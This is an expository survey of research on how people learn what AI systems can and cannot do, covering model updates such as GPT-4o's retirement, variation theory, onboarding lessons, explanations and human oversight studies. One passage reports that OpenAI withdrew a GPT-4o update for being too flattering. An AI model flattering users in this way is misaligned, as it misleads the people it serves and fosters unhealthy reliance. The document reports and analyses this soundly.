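Many people now need more than one conceptual model. In *One Is Not Enough*, Pyo, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten people in their twenties who regularly used at least two AI models to keep a diary for four days. The researchers collected 129 entries, then interviewed all ten participants. Everyone had a main AI model and used others for particular tasks. Four had the same main model at home and at work, three had a main model only for work, and three had different main models for the two.

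Their reasons for choosing a model varied in quality. One had settled on Claude for writing after a good first impression. Another followed researchers' opinions on LinkedIn, and a third switched as soon as a new model got a higher score on a coding benchmark. That last policy is risky because, as Bansal and colleagues identified, a model with a higher average score can still make new errors on the tasks a person cares about.

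Four participants checked important answers by giving them to a second model. How much this helps depends on how often the models make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right 99% of the time. If half of each model's errors are on questions the other also gets wrong, the figure falls to 94%.

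The study was small and didn't test whether anyone's beliefs about the models were accurate. Even people who use only one assistant may not have a stable conceptual model of it. Viana and colleagues found that graduate students could treat a language model as a calculator and then as a collaborator within a single interview. They argue that these contradictory ideas help people put up with its flaws.

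### When GPT-4o disappeared

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Many protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored the old model within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts during that week. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical purposes, and about 27% expressed an emotional attachment to it. Some users had spent a long time learning its quirks and building their routines around its answers. One said losing it without notice was "a huge blow to business".

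OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice, and the protest was larger than before. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) used a language model to classify 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes, 37% mentioned trust or a relationship with it, 31% its style or the quality of its responses, 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement, and 11% tailored support or a shared history of working with it. These users expected a successor to preserve what they valued, and a more capable model didn't necessarily do that.

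Users also objected to changes made while GPT-4o was still available. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. A user who didn't know this could attribute another model's answer to GPT-4o, which would make their understanding of GPT-4o less accurate.

Both studies sampled posts from a campaign to save GPT-4o, so they can't show how most users felt. The posts also record what people missed, rather than what they had predicted GPT-5 would do. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) found a similar pattern in negative reviews of another chatbot app, which often compared a new version with an earlier one, but that sample also leaves out satisfied users.

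### Whether systems should stay the same

Stable behaviour lets people keep using what they have learned, but it can also preserve faults. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering, and later listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements. Part of what users missed about GPT-4o may have been what the company was trying to remove. The same problem can arise in training. Bansal and colleagues tried training a new version of a model to imitate the old version's probabilities, which also pushed it to copy the old version's mistakes. Their penalty on new errors, by contrast, gives a model no reward for repeating old ones.

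The value of stability depends on how quickly people relearn a system after it changes and how long they then use it. In the example with 100 cases, the user loses $2.00 per hundred cases while her model is out of date and gains 20 cents per hundred once she has corrected it. If she needs 50 cases to relearn, she loses $1.00 and needs another 500 cases to recover it. The update is worthwhile for a doctor who will use the same version for years, but if a new update moves the error boundary every month, she may never recover the loss.

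Users can also learn to expect change and give recent results more weight. Suppose an assistant gets 90% of 200 answers right, and then an update lowers its accuracy to 60%. After 20 more answers, its overall accuracy is still about 87%, but its accuracy on the last 20 is about 60%. Judging by recent performance can make people too sure that they have learned a fixed rule, but it is sensible when the system may have changed.

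There is some evidence that people adapt when they know a model is new. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) found that WildChat users settled on two to four ways of phrasing requests within about five sessions. When 246 of them moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their phrasing changed about as much as a beginner's. They may have been exploring again, though they might also have brought different tasks to the new model. They had also chosen to switch, so the finding is only weak evidence of how people respond to updates they don't notice.

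Announcing an update may not be enough, because people tend to assume that it is an improvement. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had participants correct a simple game-playing agent and then judge whether the updated version was better. Participants tended to trust the updates despite being warned that they could make the agent worse. They may have done so partly because they trusted their own corrections, which wouldn't apply to an update from a company. They were better at spotting harmful updates when they saw the two versions side by side in the situation where the versions' scores differed most. To offer this comparison for a chat assistant, a developer would have to find the revealing cases among all the things people might ask.

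## Teaching people with chosen and ordered examples

A teacher can show people cases that would correct their false beliefs but that they may never see in ordinary use. Booth and colleagues proposed in 2022 that people would learn a robot's behavior faster, more accurately and more flexibly if someone deliberately chose and ordered the examples they see. The proposal draws on the theory of analogy, which also helps explain why people expect an AI to resemble a person, for how to lay examples out. It draws on variation theory for which examples to show and when.

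### Variation theory

According to the education researcher Ference Marton's variation theory of learning, people can't tell whether a feature matters until they have seen it vary. For example, someone who has only asked an assistant short questions can't notice that length matters. Length is an aspect, meaning a dimension on which cases differ, and it is a critical aspect if the assistant's behaviour depends on it.

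The theory prescribes four steps for each aspect that a teacher wants people to notice. The first is repetition, in which the learner sees the same case several times. The second is contrast, in which only the chosen aspect changes. The third is generalisation, in which the chosen aspect stays the same and everything else changes. The fourth is fusion, in which everything changes at once, as it does in ordinary life.

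Contrast usually comes before generalisation because a learner who doesn't yet know which aspect to watch can't notice that it stays the same. *How to Understand Your Robot*, an earlier workshop paper by Booth, Sharma and colleagues, notes that people still learn when teachers ignore this order, and that someone who can already pick out the aspect can often go straight to generalisation.

Teachers have used the theory for subjects from Chinese characters to chemistry. Booth and colleagues also cite experiments on varied examples. Students who practised on very different geometry problems did better on new ones, with less effort, than students who practised on similar ones. In a study of statistics problems, students did best when they saw three examples with the same structure but different stories, and those who knew the least mathematics gained most. These experiments support varying the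 examples, but they didn't test the four-step order.

### A course on citations

Suppose a chat assistant usually gives real references on widely covered topics but often invents them on rare ones. A hospital librarian wants new doctors to know this, so she builds a short course around how widely covered a topic is.

| Step | What the doctor sees | Held fixed | Varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The same request for a study on treating asthma, made five times | The whole request | Nothing but chance |
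| Contrast | That request next to the same one about stiff person syndrome, a rare disease | Field, wording, length | How common the topic is |
| Generalisation | Rare topics in medicine, law and history, in short and long requests, then common topics in the same way | How common the topic is | Field, wording, length |
| Fusion | Requests from the doctor's own work | Nothing | Everything |

Repeating examples matters with language models because their answers vary by chance. Suppose the assistant invents 4% of its references on common topics and 48% on rare ones, independently each time. If the librarian asks for one reference on each topic, she will get a real one for asthma and an invented one for the rare disease only 46% of the time (0.96 × 0.48). If she asks about the rare disease five times, there is a 96% chance that at least one reference will be invented. So she should repeat both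 requests.

She should also show the two answers side by side, with each reference next to its counterpart and marked as real or invented. Lining up corresponding parts in this way, called structural alignment, makes differences easy to see. A doctor who scrolls through a long conversation has to remember the first answer while reading the second. In the research that Booth and colleagues cite, mathematics students learned more from comparing two solutions at once than from seeing them one after the other. People learning to negotiate also benefited from comparing two cases, especially when the teacher asked them to describe what the cases had in common.

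A doctor could easily learn something false if he sees only examples in which two features change together. Suppose he makes two short requests, about asthma and diabetes, and the assistant gives him real references. He then makes two long requests, about two rare diseases, and gets invented references. The length of the requests explains these results as well as the rarity of the diseases does. If he decides that length is the cause, he will shorten his next request about a rare disease and trust the answer. He could also decide that the assistant invents references at random, and stop using it even for common topics.

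Such coincidences are likely when cases differ in many ways. If two of four answers are wrong, an irrelevant aspect with two equally likely values has a 1 in 8 chance of perfectly separating the right answers from the wrong ones. With ten irrelevant aspects, the chance that at least one does so is about 74%. A contrast pair rules out all ten, because none of them differs between its two cases.

### What robot researchers had been doing

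Booth and colleagues looked for these patterns in 35 papers about people learning from robots or teaching them. None of the papers followed the full sequence, though each used some part of one of the two theories without naming it.

Most systems in which people praise or correct a robot as it acts started with fusion, with the robot's surroundings, actions and often underlying behaviour all changing together. Systems in which people pick the better of two movements used contrast or generalisation, but some showed clips that were hard to compare because they began and ended in different places. In one study, people watched the movements one after another and had to rank them from memory.

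A few results in these papers fit the theory. People who taught a robot by demonstration benefited greatly from being able to replay its actions. A robot learned more from people's corrections when it changed one feature at a time than when it changed several. Sequeira and Gervasio used fusion alone and had trouble finding the right amount of variation. Too much confused people about what the program could do, and too little led them to overestimate or underestimate its competence.

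The review shows that the sequence was new to this field, but it is weak evidence that the sequence works. Booth and colleagues picked papers mainly for their relevance and influence, and most of the systems were meant to help robots, not people, learn. Booth said in MIT News' *How to help humans understand robots* that researchers rarely show people a robot's mistakes because doing so seems counterintuitive. Booth planned to rebuild some of the earlier experiments to see whether the theories helped.

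### Choosing revealing examples

A robot can face too many situations to show people all of them, so researchers have written programs that pick a few. Booth and colleagues describe several methods, three of which suit different purposes.

One method looks for critical states, situations in which the choice of action matters a great deal. Many robots estimate how well things will turn out if they take action a in situation s, a number called Q(s, a). A simple measure of how critical a situation is would be

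importance(s) = highest Q(s, a) − lowest Q(s, a)

Suppose a delivery robot in an empty corridor estimates a score of 10 for keeping left and 9.9 for keeping right. The difference is only 0.1, so there is little point in showing people the corridor. At a busy road, it estimates 10 for waiting and −90 for crossing, a difference of 100, so people should see what it does there. But if the robot's estimates don't reflect a road's danger, the method may leave out the example people most need.

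Another method helps people choose between two robots or two versions of one. Earlier programs had found important situations for each version separately, so the clips they showed often had little in common. Amitai and Amir instead ran both versions in parallel and looked for policy disagreements, situations where the two would act differently. They then showed what each version did from the same starting point, which uses both contrast and structural alignment. A developer could do something similar for a chat assistant by giving two versions the same requests and showing people only the requests where the answers differ in substance.

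The third method picks examples that reveal a robot's objective. For example, the objective might penalize crossing mud by an amount people don't know. They can't learn that amount by watching the robot cross a dry floor. But if it takes two extra steps to avoid mud, then crosses mud when avoiding it would take six, they can infer that the penalty is between that of two and six extra steps.

Teaching people with chosen and ordered examples is a form of machine teaching, which *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve* (2022) describes as finding the smallest set of examples that will teach something to a learner who learns in a known way. For robots, researchers usually assume that people infer a robot's objective from its actions, which they call inverse reinforcement learning. In a doctoral thesis on such methods, Lee (2024) objects that this assumption ignores how hard each example is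 for a person to learn from, which matters because the smallest set of examples may also be the most difficult.

Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, found that people who had seen examples of a program's behaviour extrapolated in different ways, even on the same task. Some inferred an objective, while others imitated, expecting the program to do what it had done in the most similar situation they had seen. An imitator who had watched a robot avoid mud would expect it to avoid mud again, however long the detour.

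A person who learns by imitating the program needs to see many kinds of situation, while a person who infers its objectives needs a few examples that narrow down what those objectives could be. In computer simulations of three tasks, choosing examples to suit the way the learner extrapolated was important. With real people, the choice only sometimes affected how well they could predict the program. Lage and colleagues suggest letting people help select their own examples.

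### The limits of just watching

A simpler approach is to show people many examples and let them work out the pattern. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, tested this with a two-armed robot that reached for a bottle on a table. They designed the test to favor learning. Participants watched the robot reach for the bottle in 13 places, from the simplest movement to the most complex, and knew they were supposed to learn how it moved.

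Before and after training, participants chose which of three filmed movements they expected the robot to make, so guessing would give about 33% accuracy. With fairly natural movements, their accuracy rose from 62% to 77%. With less natural ones, in which the robot moved its shoulder more and its wrist less than a person would, it rose from 34% to 48%. In the first experiment, accuracy didn't improve for bottle positions at the edge of the table that had been left out of the training.

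The researchers also showed other participants 21 or 29 of the less natural movements instead of 13. Accuracy was no better with 21 and was lower with 29. The drop may have been due to chance, or the extra examples may have confused participants. But like the word-guessing study, the result suggests that more experience of the same kind doesn't reliably correct a conceptual model.

Watching the robot also made people bolder. In a third experiment, 16 people stood as close to the real robot as they thought safe. After seeing videos of its movements, they stood about seven inches closer on average. Their average distance was then about right, so they had learned something, but half of them stood close enough for the arm to hit them.

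### Adding contrast

*Varying How We Teach* (Horter, Glassman and colleagues, 2023) repeated the prediction task to see whether contrast would help. The robot moved its joints one at a time, starting with the wrist. In the test, participants picked its real movement from three videos. The other two showed a natural movement and a movement that started with the shoulder.

People who got no teaching were right 2% of the time, far worse than guessing, because nearly all expected the natural movement. A second group watched 14 videos of the robot's real movements. A third group watched seven pairs, each showing the real movement beside the shoulder-first one, with the correct one labeled.

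| Average accuracy | No teaching | Correct movements only | Correct and incorrect pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All test cases | 2.0% | 52.4% | 70.2% |
| Positions seen in teaching | – | 57.1% | 65.8% |
| New positions | – | 50.0% | 72.4% |

Contrast helped most in new positions, where a flexible model should have an advantage, even though the contrast group had seen only half as many positions. But the evidence is weaker than it looks. Each group had about 20 people, and the overall gain over watching correct movements wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.08). The difference in new positions was significant (p = 0.01), but that test seems to have counted each person twice, and both p-values match one-sided tests, which make significance easier to reach.

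The test also favoured the third group. One of the two wrong answers was a shoulder-first movement, which that group had seen repeatedly and knew to be wrong. The other group had never seen one. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from learning to reject that movement rather than from understanding the robot better. A fairer test would include wrong movements that nobody had seen.

Horter and colleagues didn't test the later steps separately or vary their order. So the experiment supports showing people what a system doesn't do, but it can't establish whether the full sequence is better than contrast alone.

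### Teaching people where a model fails

Researchers use the term onboarding for teaching people, before they use an AI system, when to rely on it. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag used nine examples to teach people where an AI was reliable. People could answer questions about Wikipedia passages themselves or let the AI answer.

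To pick the examples, the researchers assumed that people facing a new question go by the most similar examples they remember, and fall back on old habits if nothing is similar enough. Each example therefore has a radius, which sets how similar a question must be for the example to apply. A program added one example at a time, choosing the example and radius that would most reduce this imaginary learner's errors. The researchers proved that this method achieves at least 63% of the best possible reduction, provided that people learn in the assumed way and the same decision is right for every case within a radius.

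For each example, participants answered the question or passed it to the AI, then learned the correct answer and the AI's answer. They also saw two similar questions, one where the lesson applied and one where it didn't. Finally, they wrote a rule in their own words.

The researchers had first looked for patterns in the errors of a real model but found only a few small ones, so they used a simulated AI that was always right on some topics, such as music or football, and always wrong on others. Even so, only 25 of the 50 people who got this teaching wrote down the right lessons. Some of the others drew lessons that were too broad. For example, they wrote that the AI was good at questions about people when it was good only at questions about musicians.

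The researchers scored answers from 0 to 100 by how far their words overlapped with the correct ones. People who had learned the right lessons scored 62.8, and those who hadn't scored 53.5. The lessons may not have caused the difference, since more attentive people may have been better both at learning them and at answering. The taught group as a whole scored 58.2, compared with 57.6 for an untaught group. But the untaught group could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it, so the comparison understates what teaching can do.

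A later study, *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023), gave people the rule instead of having them work it out. A program searched for groups of cases in which people relied on an AI too much or too little, and a language model described each group in words. Each description improved as the program found similar cases that the description wrongly included or left out. In one illustration, the first description was of motorways at night, and the final one added that the road was clear of traffic.

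Each lesson began with a single case, which the participant tried with the AI's help. She then learned whether she and the AI were right, read the description of the case's group, and saw how accurate people and the AI were across that group. Afterwards, she repeated the lessons she had got wrong. One task was to spot traffic lights in blurred photographs, and the other to answer exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. Some participants also saw recommendations during the test about when to use the AI.

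| Average accuracy | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, after lessons, with recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Person with AI, recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

With traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points compared with using the AI without lessons, and this was the only significant improvement. It isn't clear how much of the gain came from the descriptions. People who got a simpler training, with practice and feedback on cases chosen by another method but no descriptions, reached 80.4%. The gap between them and the people who got the lessons was about two points, which could easily be chance with groups of 50.

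With exam questions, the lessons made no difference. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 was so much better than the participants that there was little to gain from knowing when to ignore it. Its answers also came with explanations, some of which expressed uncertainty, so people may already have learned from them what the lessons were meant to teach.

### Why the lessons failed with a language model

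In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues looked for other reasons. Perhaps the model's errors had no pattern to teach, the program had described the patterns badly, or accuracy on the exam questions was the wrong way to judge the lessons.

They used two measures to decide whether a group of cases is worth teaching:

coverage = errors in the group / all errors

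error ratio = errors in the group / correct answers in the group

Suppose the librarian checks 200 of the assistant's references and finds that 6 of the 150 on common topics are invented, as are 24 of the 50 on rare topics. Rare topics then account for 24 of the 30 invented references, a coverage of 80%, and have 24 invented references to 26 real ones, an error ratio of 0.92. Doctors taught to distrust a group with high coverage but a low error ratio, such as "medical questions", would avoid too many good answers. A group with a high error ratio but low coverage would include so few of the errors that it would hardly be worth remembering.

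Stringham and colleagues counted a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning that at least one answer in three was wrong. In a set of school mathematics problems sorted by skill, GPT-3.5 had five such groups, which covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11.2%, so teaching people about that group would not warn them about nearly nine in ten of the model's errors.

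The descriptions were weaker. The researchers scored how closely automatic descriptions matched the known groups, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). The method from the 2023 study never averaged above 3.25, and descriptions that score 3 often leave out something important. Giving a language model all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common usually worked better, scoring up to about 4.5.

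The researchers then taught 20 people the descriptions from the 2023 study. Before and after the teaching, each person said whether they would use the AI for each of the same 20 exam questions. The researchers used these decisions to score how well people anticipated the AI's failures, and 18 of the 20 improved. The effect was large (0.88 standard deviations).

The average combines very different results across subjects. Accuracy at predicting failures rose from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Stringham and colleagues think people applied descriptions to questions that the descriptions didn't clearly fit. A doctor could make the same mistake with the librarian's rule if she thought a topic was common because her own department dealt with it every day.

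There was no untaught group, so some of the improvement may have come from considering the same questions twice, though that can't easily explain why nearly all the subject areas where participants improved were ones the descriptions mentioned. But the participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, whom the researchers recruited after online workers had often misunderstood the task. It is therefore uncertain whether Stringham and colleagues are right that the two studies disagree only because they measured different things.

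Their argument is still plausible. Someone may know that an AI will probably get a statistics question wrong without knowing the answer herself. That knowledge won't help her in an exam, but elsewhere she could ask a colleague or look the answer up. Predicting failures well is therefore useful even if her test score stays the same.

Variation theory itself has been tested less with language models. *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (2024) used the theory to design ways of displaying many answers at once, but noted that researchers had not yet collected evidence on whether the theory helps people form mental models of language models. *Leveraging Variation Theory in Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Optimized Active Learning* (2024) applied the theory to training AI systems rather than to teaching people.

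*Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* (2024) comes closer. Participants labelled examples to train a model, and saw altered versions of each example designed according to variation theory. The altered versions had no obvious benefit on their own, but they helped when the display lined up the differences, and participants said they gained insight into the model's behaviour. For the librarian, this suggests that the layout of a contrast pair may matter as much as the choice of pair, though labelling data is a different task from predicting what a chat assistant will get wrong.

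### What the teacher has to know first

The librarian could build her course only because she already knew that rare topics were the problem. A teacher can use variation theory to decide how to teach a critical aspect, but not to find one. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that choosing and grouping aspects is a design task that takes a lot of experimentation, and that a teacher usually can't guarantee that the chosen aspect is critical.

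Checking past answers helps if someone has labelled them in a useful way. The librarian can calculate the error rate for rare topics only if she thinks to sort the references by rarity. If an assistant accepts any request, there is no limit to the number of aspects someone could sort its answers by.

Changing one aspect at a time can also miss errors that depend on two aspects together. In the earlier example, the assistant fails only on long legal documents. A teacher who starts with a short market report will see no failure if she lengthens it or swaps it for a short contract, and she may conclude that neither length nor topic matters. If she starts with a long contract that the assistant gets wrong, she can remove the failure by shortening the contract or by replacing it with a long market report, which shows that both aspects matter. It is therefore better to begin a contrast with a known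 failure. Such a contrast also provides the evidence that someone in a learning trap never collects.

The method suits some errors better than others. A teacher can build a contrast pair from one of the isolated failures Kelly and colleagues found on easy questions, but the pair would teach people to watch for a detail that may not matter anywhere else. For these errors, it may be more useful to teach people how often the assistant fails than where it fails.

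### When chosen examples mislead

Examples that reveal a system's limits are not typical of its behaviour. Half the cases in the librarian's contrast step concern rare topics, so about 26% of the references in it will be invented, compared with 15% in the sample she checked. A doctor who assumes the course reflects everyday use will trust the assistant too little, while someone who sees only critical states that a robot handles well may trust the robot too much. Fusion can correct this if the teacher draws the final cases at random from real requests, rather than picking interesting ones, and tells people that she has done so.

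A teacher may also want to mislead. Mozannar and colleagues warn that a teacher who fabricated the AI's answers could make people learn any rule about when to rely on it. A company could mislead people without fabricating answers, by building a course only from the AI's real successes.

Lessons can also become outdated, because an update can change where a model makes errors. Error patterns differed between models even on the same mathematics problems, where Stringham and colleagues found one group worth teaching for GPT-4o, four for Claude 3 Opus and seven for Claude 3 Haiku. The librarian can run her contrast pairs again after each update. If the model now gives real references on the rare topics, the old lesson no longer holds. Otherwise it still does, but her pairs don't test for new errors on topics that used to be safe.

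## Correcting people's models with explanations and instruction

Choosing and ordering examples takes work, so the hospital librarian might prefer to tell the new doctors how the assistant works or where it fails, or to have it explain each answer. Each approach gives the doctors different information and so can change different beliefs.

| What people learn | The librarian's version | Belief it can change | What it leaves open |
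|---|---|---|---|
| How the system works | It writes references by predicting likely words, without looking them up | What the system uses and what affects its answers | Which references will be wrong |
| Where it fails | It invents about half of its references on rare topics | Where the error boundary runs | Whether this is still true after an update |
| Why it gave one answer | It picked this study because it is the largest on asthma | What decided this answer | What will decide the next one |

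A doctor who learns only how the assistant works still has to deduce that it is more likely to fail on rare topics. Telling her where it fails saves her that step. The onboarding lessons with examples were meant to do this, but had mixed results.

Explanations of single answers can be informative without helping people predict what a system will do. *Evaluating XAI* compared explanations that stated the rule behind a system's advice with explanations that gave examples of past cases. The rules helped people identify the factor that had decided a piece of advice, but neither kind of explanation taught people to predict what the system would do.

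*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a task that directly measures how well people predict a language model's answers. People see the model's answer to one question and guess whether it will answer yes or no to a follow-up, first without an explanation and then with one that gives the model's reasoning on the follow-up. The instructions tell them to guess the model's answer even if they think it is wrong, so knowing the subject isn't enough to guess well. But better guesses with an explanation wouldn't prove that people could predict later answers without one.

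### A tutorial on a music recommender

*Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people form a better conceptual model of a system if someone explains how it works. The study used AuPair, a system that created personal radio stations. Users started a station with an artist's name, then adjusted it by rating songs, saying what was wrong with them, or asking for more or less music that fit a description.

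All 62 participants had a 15-minute lesson on the controls. About half had another 15 minutes on how AuPair chose songs, including which audio features it measured, where it got its descriptions of artists, and how it determined whether two artists were similar. Everyone then used AuPair as they liked over five days.

Knowing how AuPair compared artists could help people control it, because it gave more weight to unusual descriptions. A common version of the measure it used is

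weight = how often the word describes the artist × log(all artists / artists the word describes)

Suppose that, out of 5,000 artists, "oldies" describes 1,000 and "Merseybeat" describes 10. If both words describe the Beatles equally often, "Merseybeat" gets nearly four times the weight. Someone who knows that rarer words get more weight will ask for "Merseybeat", while someone who knows only how to enter a description may try "oldies", get mixed results, and conclude that descriptions have little effect.

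The researchers scored people's models with six questions. Each gave a goal, such as hearing more artists like the Beatles, and four possible actions. Participants chose the action they thought best and said how many options they could rule out, which gave a confidence value from 1 to 4.

soundness = sum of (correctness × confidence)

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so scores run from −24 to +24. A person who gets four questions right with a confidence of 3 and two wrong with a confidence of 4 scores 12 − 8 = 4. The formula mixes accuracy with confidence, but the comparison between the groups was almost the same when the researchers ignored confidence.

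People who had the extra lesson scored higher immediately afterwards and still did five days later. Neither group's average changed significantly in between, so using AuPair didn't measurably improve people's understanding of how it worked. Yet the group without the extra lesson became more confident that they understood it. Their average rating of their own understanding rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, about the same as the other group's 5.3. This is direct evidence that using an AI system can make people more confident in their understanding of it even when that understanding hasn't improved.

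The extra lesson did not significantly affect people's satisfaction with the music. People whose scores improved more over the five days were more likely to think adjusting AuPair was worth the effort, but the improvement explained only 7% of the variation in their answers. The lesson may have made people more confident with computers in general. Confidence rose for 22 of the 30 people who had the lesson and 16 of the 32 who didn't, though a direct comparison falls just short of statistical significance.

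### Simple explanations and full ones

In a second study, *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) varied the explanations. They called an explanation sound if everything in it is true of the system, and complete if it covers the whole system. A simplified explanation may be complete but unsound, and a detailed account of one component may be sound but incomplete.

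The new recommender found 15 listeners with similar tastes to the participant and took artists from their playlists. Then 100 decision trees, each a set of rules about features such as tempo and loudness, voted on which songs to play. Seventeen people listened to up to eight songs and received explanations on paper. The soundest explanations showed a sample of the 100 trees. The less sound ones described the decision as if a single tree, or even a single feature, had made it. The most complete explanations showed all 15 similar listeners and a diagram of the whole process.

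The researchers counted each person's correct statements about the recommender, subtracted the incorrect ones, and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10. People given explanations that were both very sound and very complete got three of the four best scores, the highest being 8.4. The researchers had expected moderately sound and complete explanations to work best, but most people given those scored near the bottom. People given sound but incomplete explanations also scored badly.

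Each group had only four or five people, so these rankings are rough. The scoring also favoured the soundest explanations, because it counted saying that a single tree had made the decision as a mistake, even though the moderately sound explanations had described it that way. Some people may have lost points for believing what they read, and the study didn't test whether they were any worse at predicting the recommender's choices.

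Reading accurate information didn't always correct people's false beliefs. Every participant had a full list of the features the music recommender used, but each at some point assumed it had information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice. One read the list several times and still asked whether the computer took lyrics into account. People notice voices and lyrics when they choose music, so participants seem to have projected their own way of choosing onto the recommender.

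Participants also paid far more attention to the explanation of the current song than to the diagram of the whole process. Yet half of those who referred to the diagram described the process correctly, a higher share than for any other explanation. A developer who explains only single outputs may therefore get people's attention but teach them less about how the system works than a diagram would.

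### Practice with a speech translator

In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) had people learn about a system by playing a game. The 45 players, whose French ranged from basic to fluent, heard 16 passages of French and read an English machine translation of each. They could have any sentences they distrusted replaced with a professional translation before a second program tried to answer a multiple-choice question using only the English text. Players didn't answer the questions themselves, so they couldn't make up for a bad translation with general knowledge.

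Players earned up to 12 points for a right answer, minus a deduction for each sentence they replaced. In a four-sentence passage, a right answer earned 9 points after one replacement, 6 after two, and none after all four. Players lost 6 points for a wrong answer. In 11 of the passages, a translation error would make the program answer wrongly, while the other five needed no changes. Players therefore had to judge which errors mattered for the question, as people do when they decide whether a translation is good enough for their purpose.

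Accepting every translation would have scored 5 × 12 − 11 × 6 = −6, and replacing every sentence would have scored 0. If each passage had four sentences and each faulty passage had one bad sentence, perfect play would have scored 5 × 12 + 11 × 9 = 159. The average score was 45, so players knew something about when the translator failed but were far from perfect.

Overall, players improved as the game went on. Those with intermediate French improved fastest, perhaps because the fluent players did well from the start. Players with basic French didn't improve. They replaced more and more sentences to avoid wrong answers, and fell further behind the best possible score.

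This suggests that people learn from practice only if they can recognise a mistake. But besides sorting players by their French, the researchers moved them up or down a group according to how closely their ratings of translation quality matched an automatic score. Players were therefore in the "fluent" group partly because they were good at judging translations, which makes it less surprising that this group did best.

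### Which errors people learned to spot

Players learned most quickly from translations that were incomplete or unnatural, and from errors caused by noise or similar-sounding words. They seem to have been wary of rare words and names from the start, since they did comparatively well on these errors but hardly improved. They had the most trouble with topic. The translator did worse on sport than on science, but players rarely took this into account, even though they knew every passage was about one or the other. There were only 11 faulty passages, so each of these trends is based on a few questions.

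In variation theory's terms, topic was a critical aspect that players failed to notice. Han and colleagues think players found it hard to recognise a passage's topic during the game. Awkward wording is easier to notice, but it is probably a less useful sign with chat assistants, which can write an invented reference as smoothly as a real one.

The researchers also gave some players help. One group could read the system's transcription of the speech, which showed whether it had misheard a word. Another saw the errors in the translation highlighted. The table gives average scores, with four to seven people in each combination of language skill and help.

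| Help | Basic French | Intermediate | Fluent | All | Questions right (all) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.6 | 30.0 | 71.0 | 46.9 | 64.6% |
| Transcription | 34.0 | 56.7 | 54.2 | 49.8 | 68.0% |
| Highlighted errors | 41.8 | 34.1 | 43.0 | 38.5 | 70.0% |

Transcriptions mainly helped players with intermediate French, who could presumably compare the written words with what they heard. Fluent players did worse with them, perhaps because they read instead of listening carefully. The overall gain of about three points is too small to mean much in groups of 15.

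Highlights led to the most correct answers but the lowest scores, because players tended to replace any highlighted sentence, even if its errors didn't affect the question. Han and colleagues regard this as over-reliance. A player who follows the highlights doesn't need to learn what kinds of speech the translator gets wrong. The highlights were also better than most users could expect, because the program that made them had access to a correct English version of each passage.

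The researchers conclude that transcriptions help people form better models but highlights don't. That is plausible, but they never took the help away. A fairer test of what people had learned would have had everyone play a few final rounds unaided.

### When understanding doesn't improve oversight

In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who know how a writing assistant works are better at catching its mistakes. They recruited 48 people who knew little about such tools. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The others watched a nine-minute version that also explained how a language model continues the text already in the document and how the software filters the suggestions before showing them.

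Everyone then had 15 to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job. The researchers had added a spelling or grammar mistake to two of every five suggestions.

| Average result | "How to use it" video | "How it works" video |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding test, out of 7 | 5.2 | 6.1 |
| Share of the letter the person wrote | 61% | 58% |
| Accepted suggestions that contained a mistake | 15% | 23% |
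| Faulty suggestions accepted per 300 words | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ease of use, out of 5 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Flow and clarity of the letter, out of 5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The longer video improved people's understanding of the assistant but not their oversight of it. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how often they asked for suggestions, accepted them, edited them or gave the assistant instructions. But people who saw the longer video accepted more faulty suggestions, and their letters contained more language errors, as counted by the writing checker Grammarly. The researchers rated the two groups' letters about equally for relevance, flow and tone.

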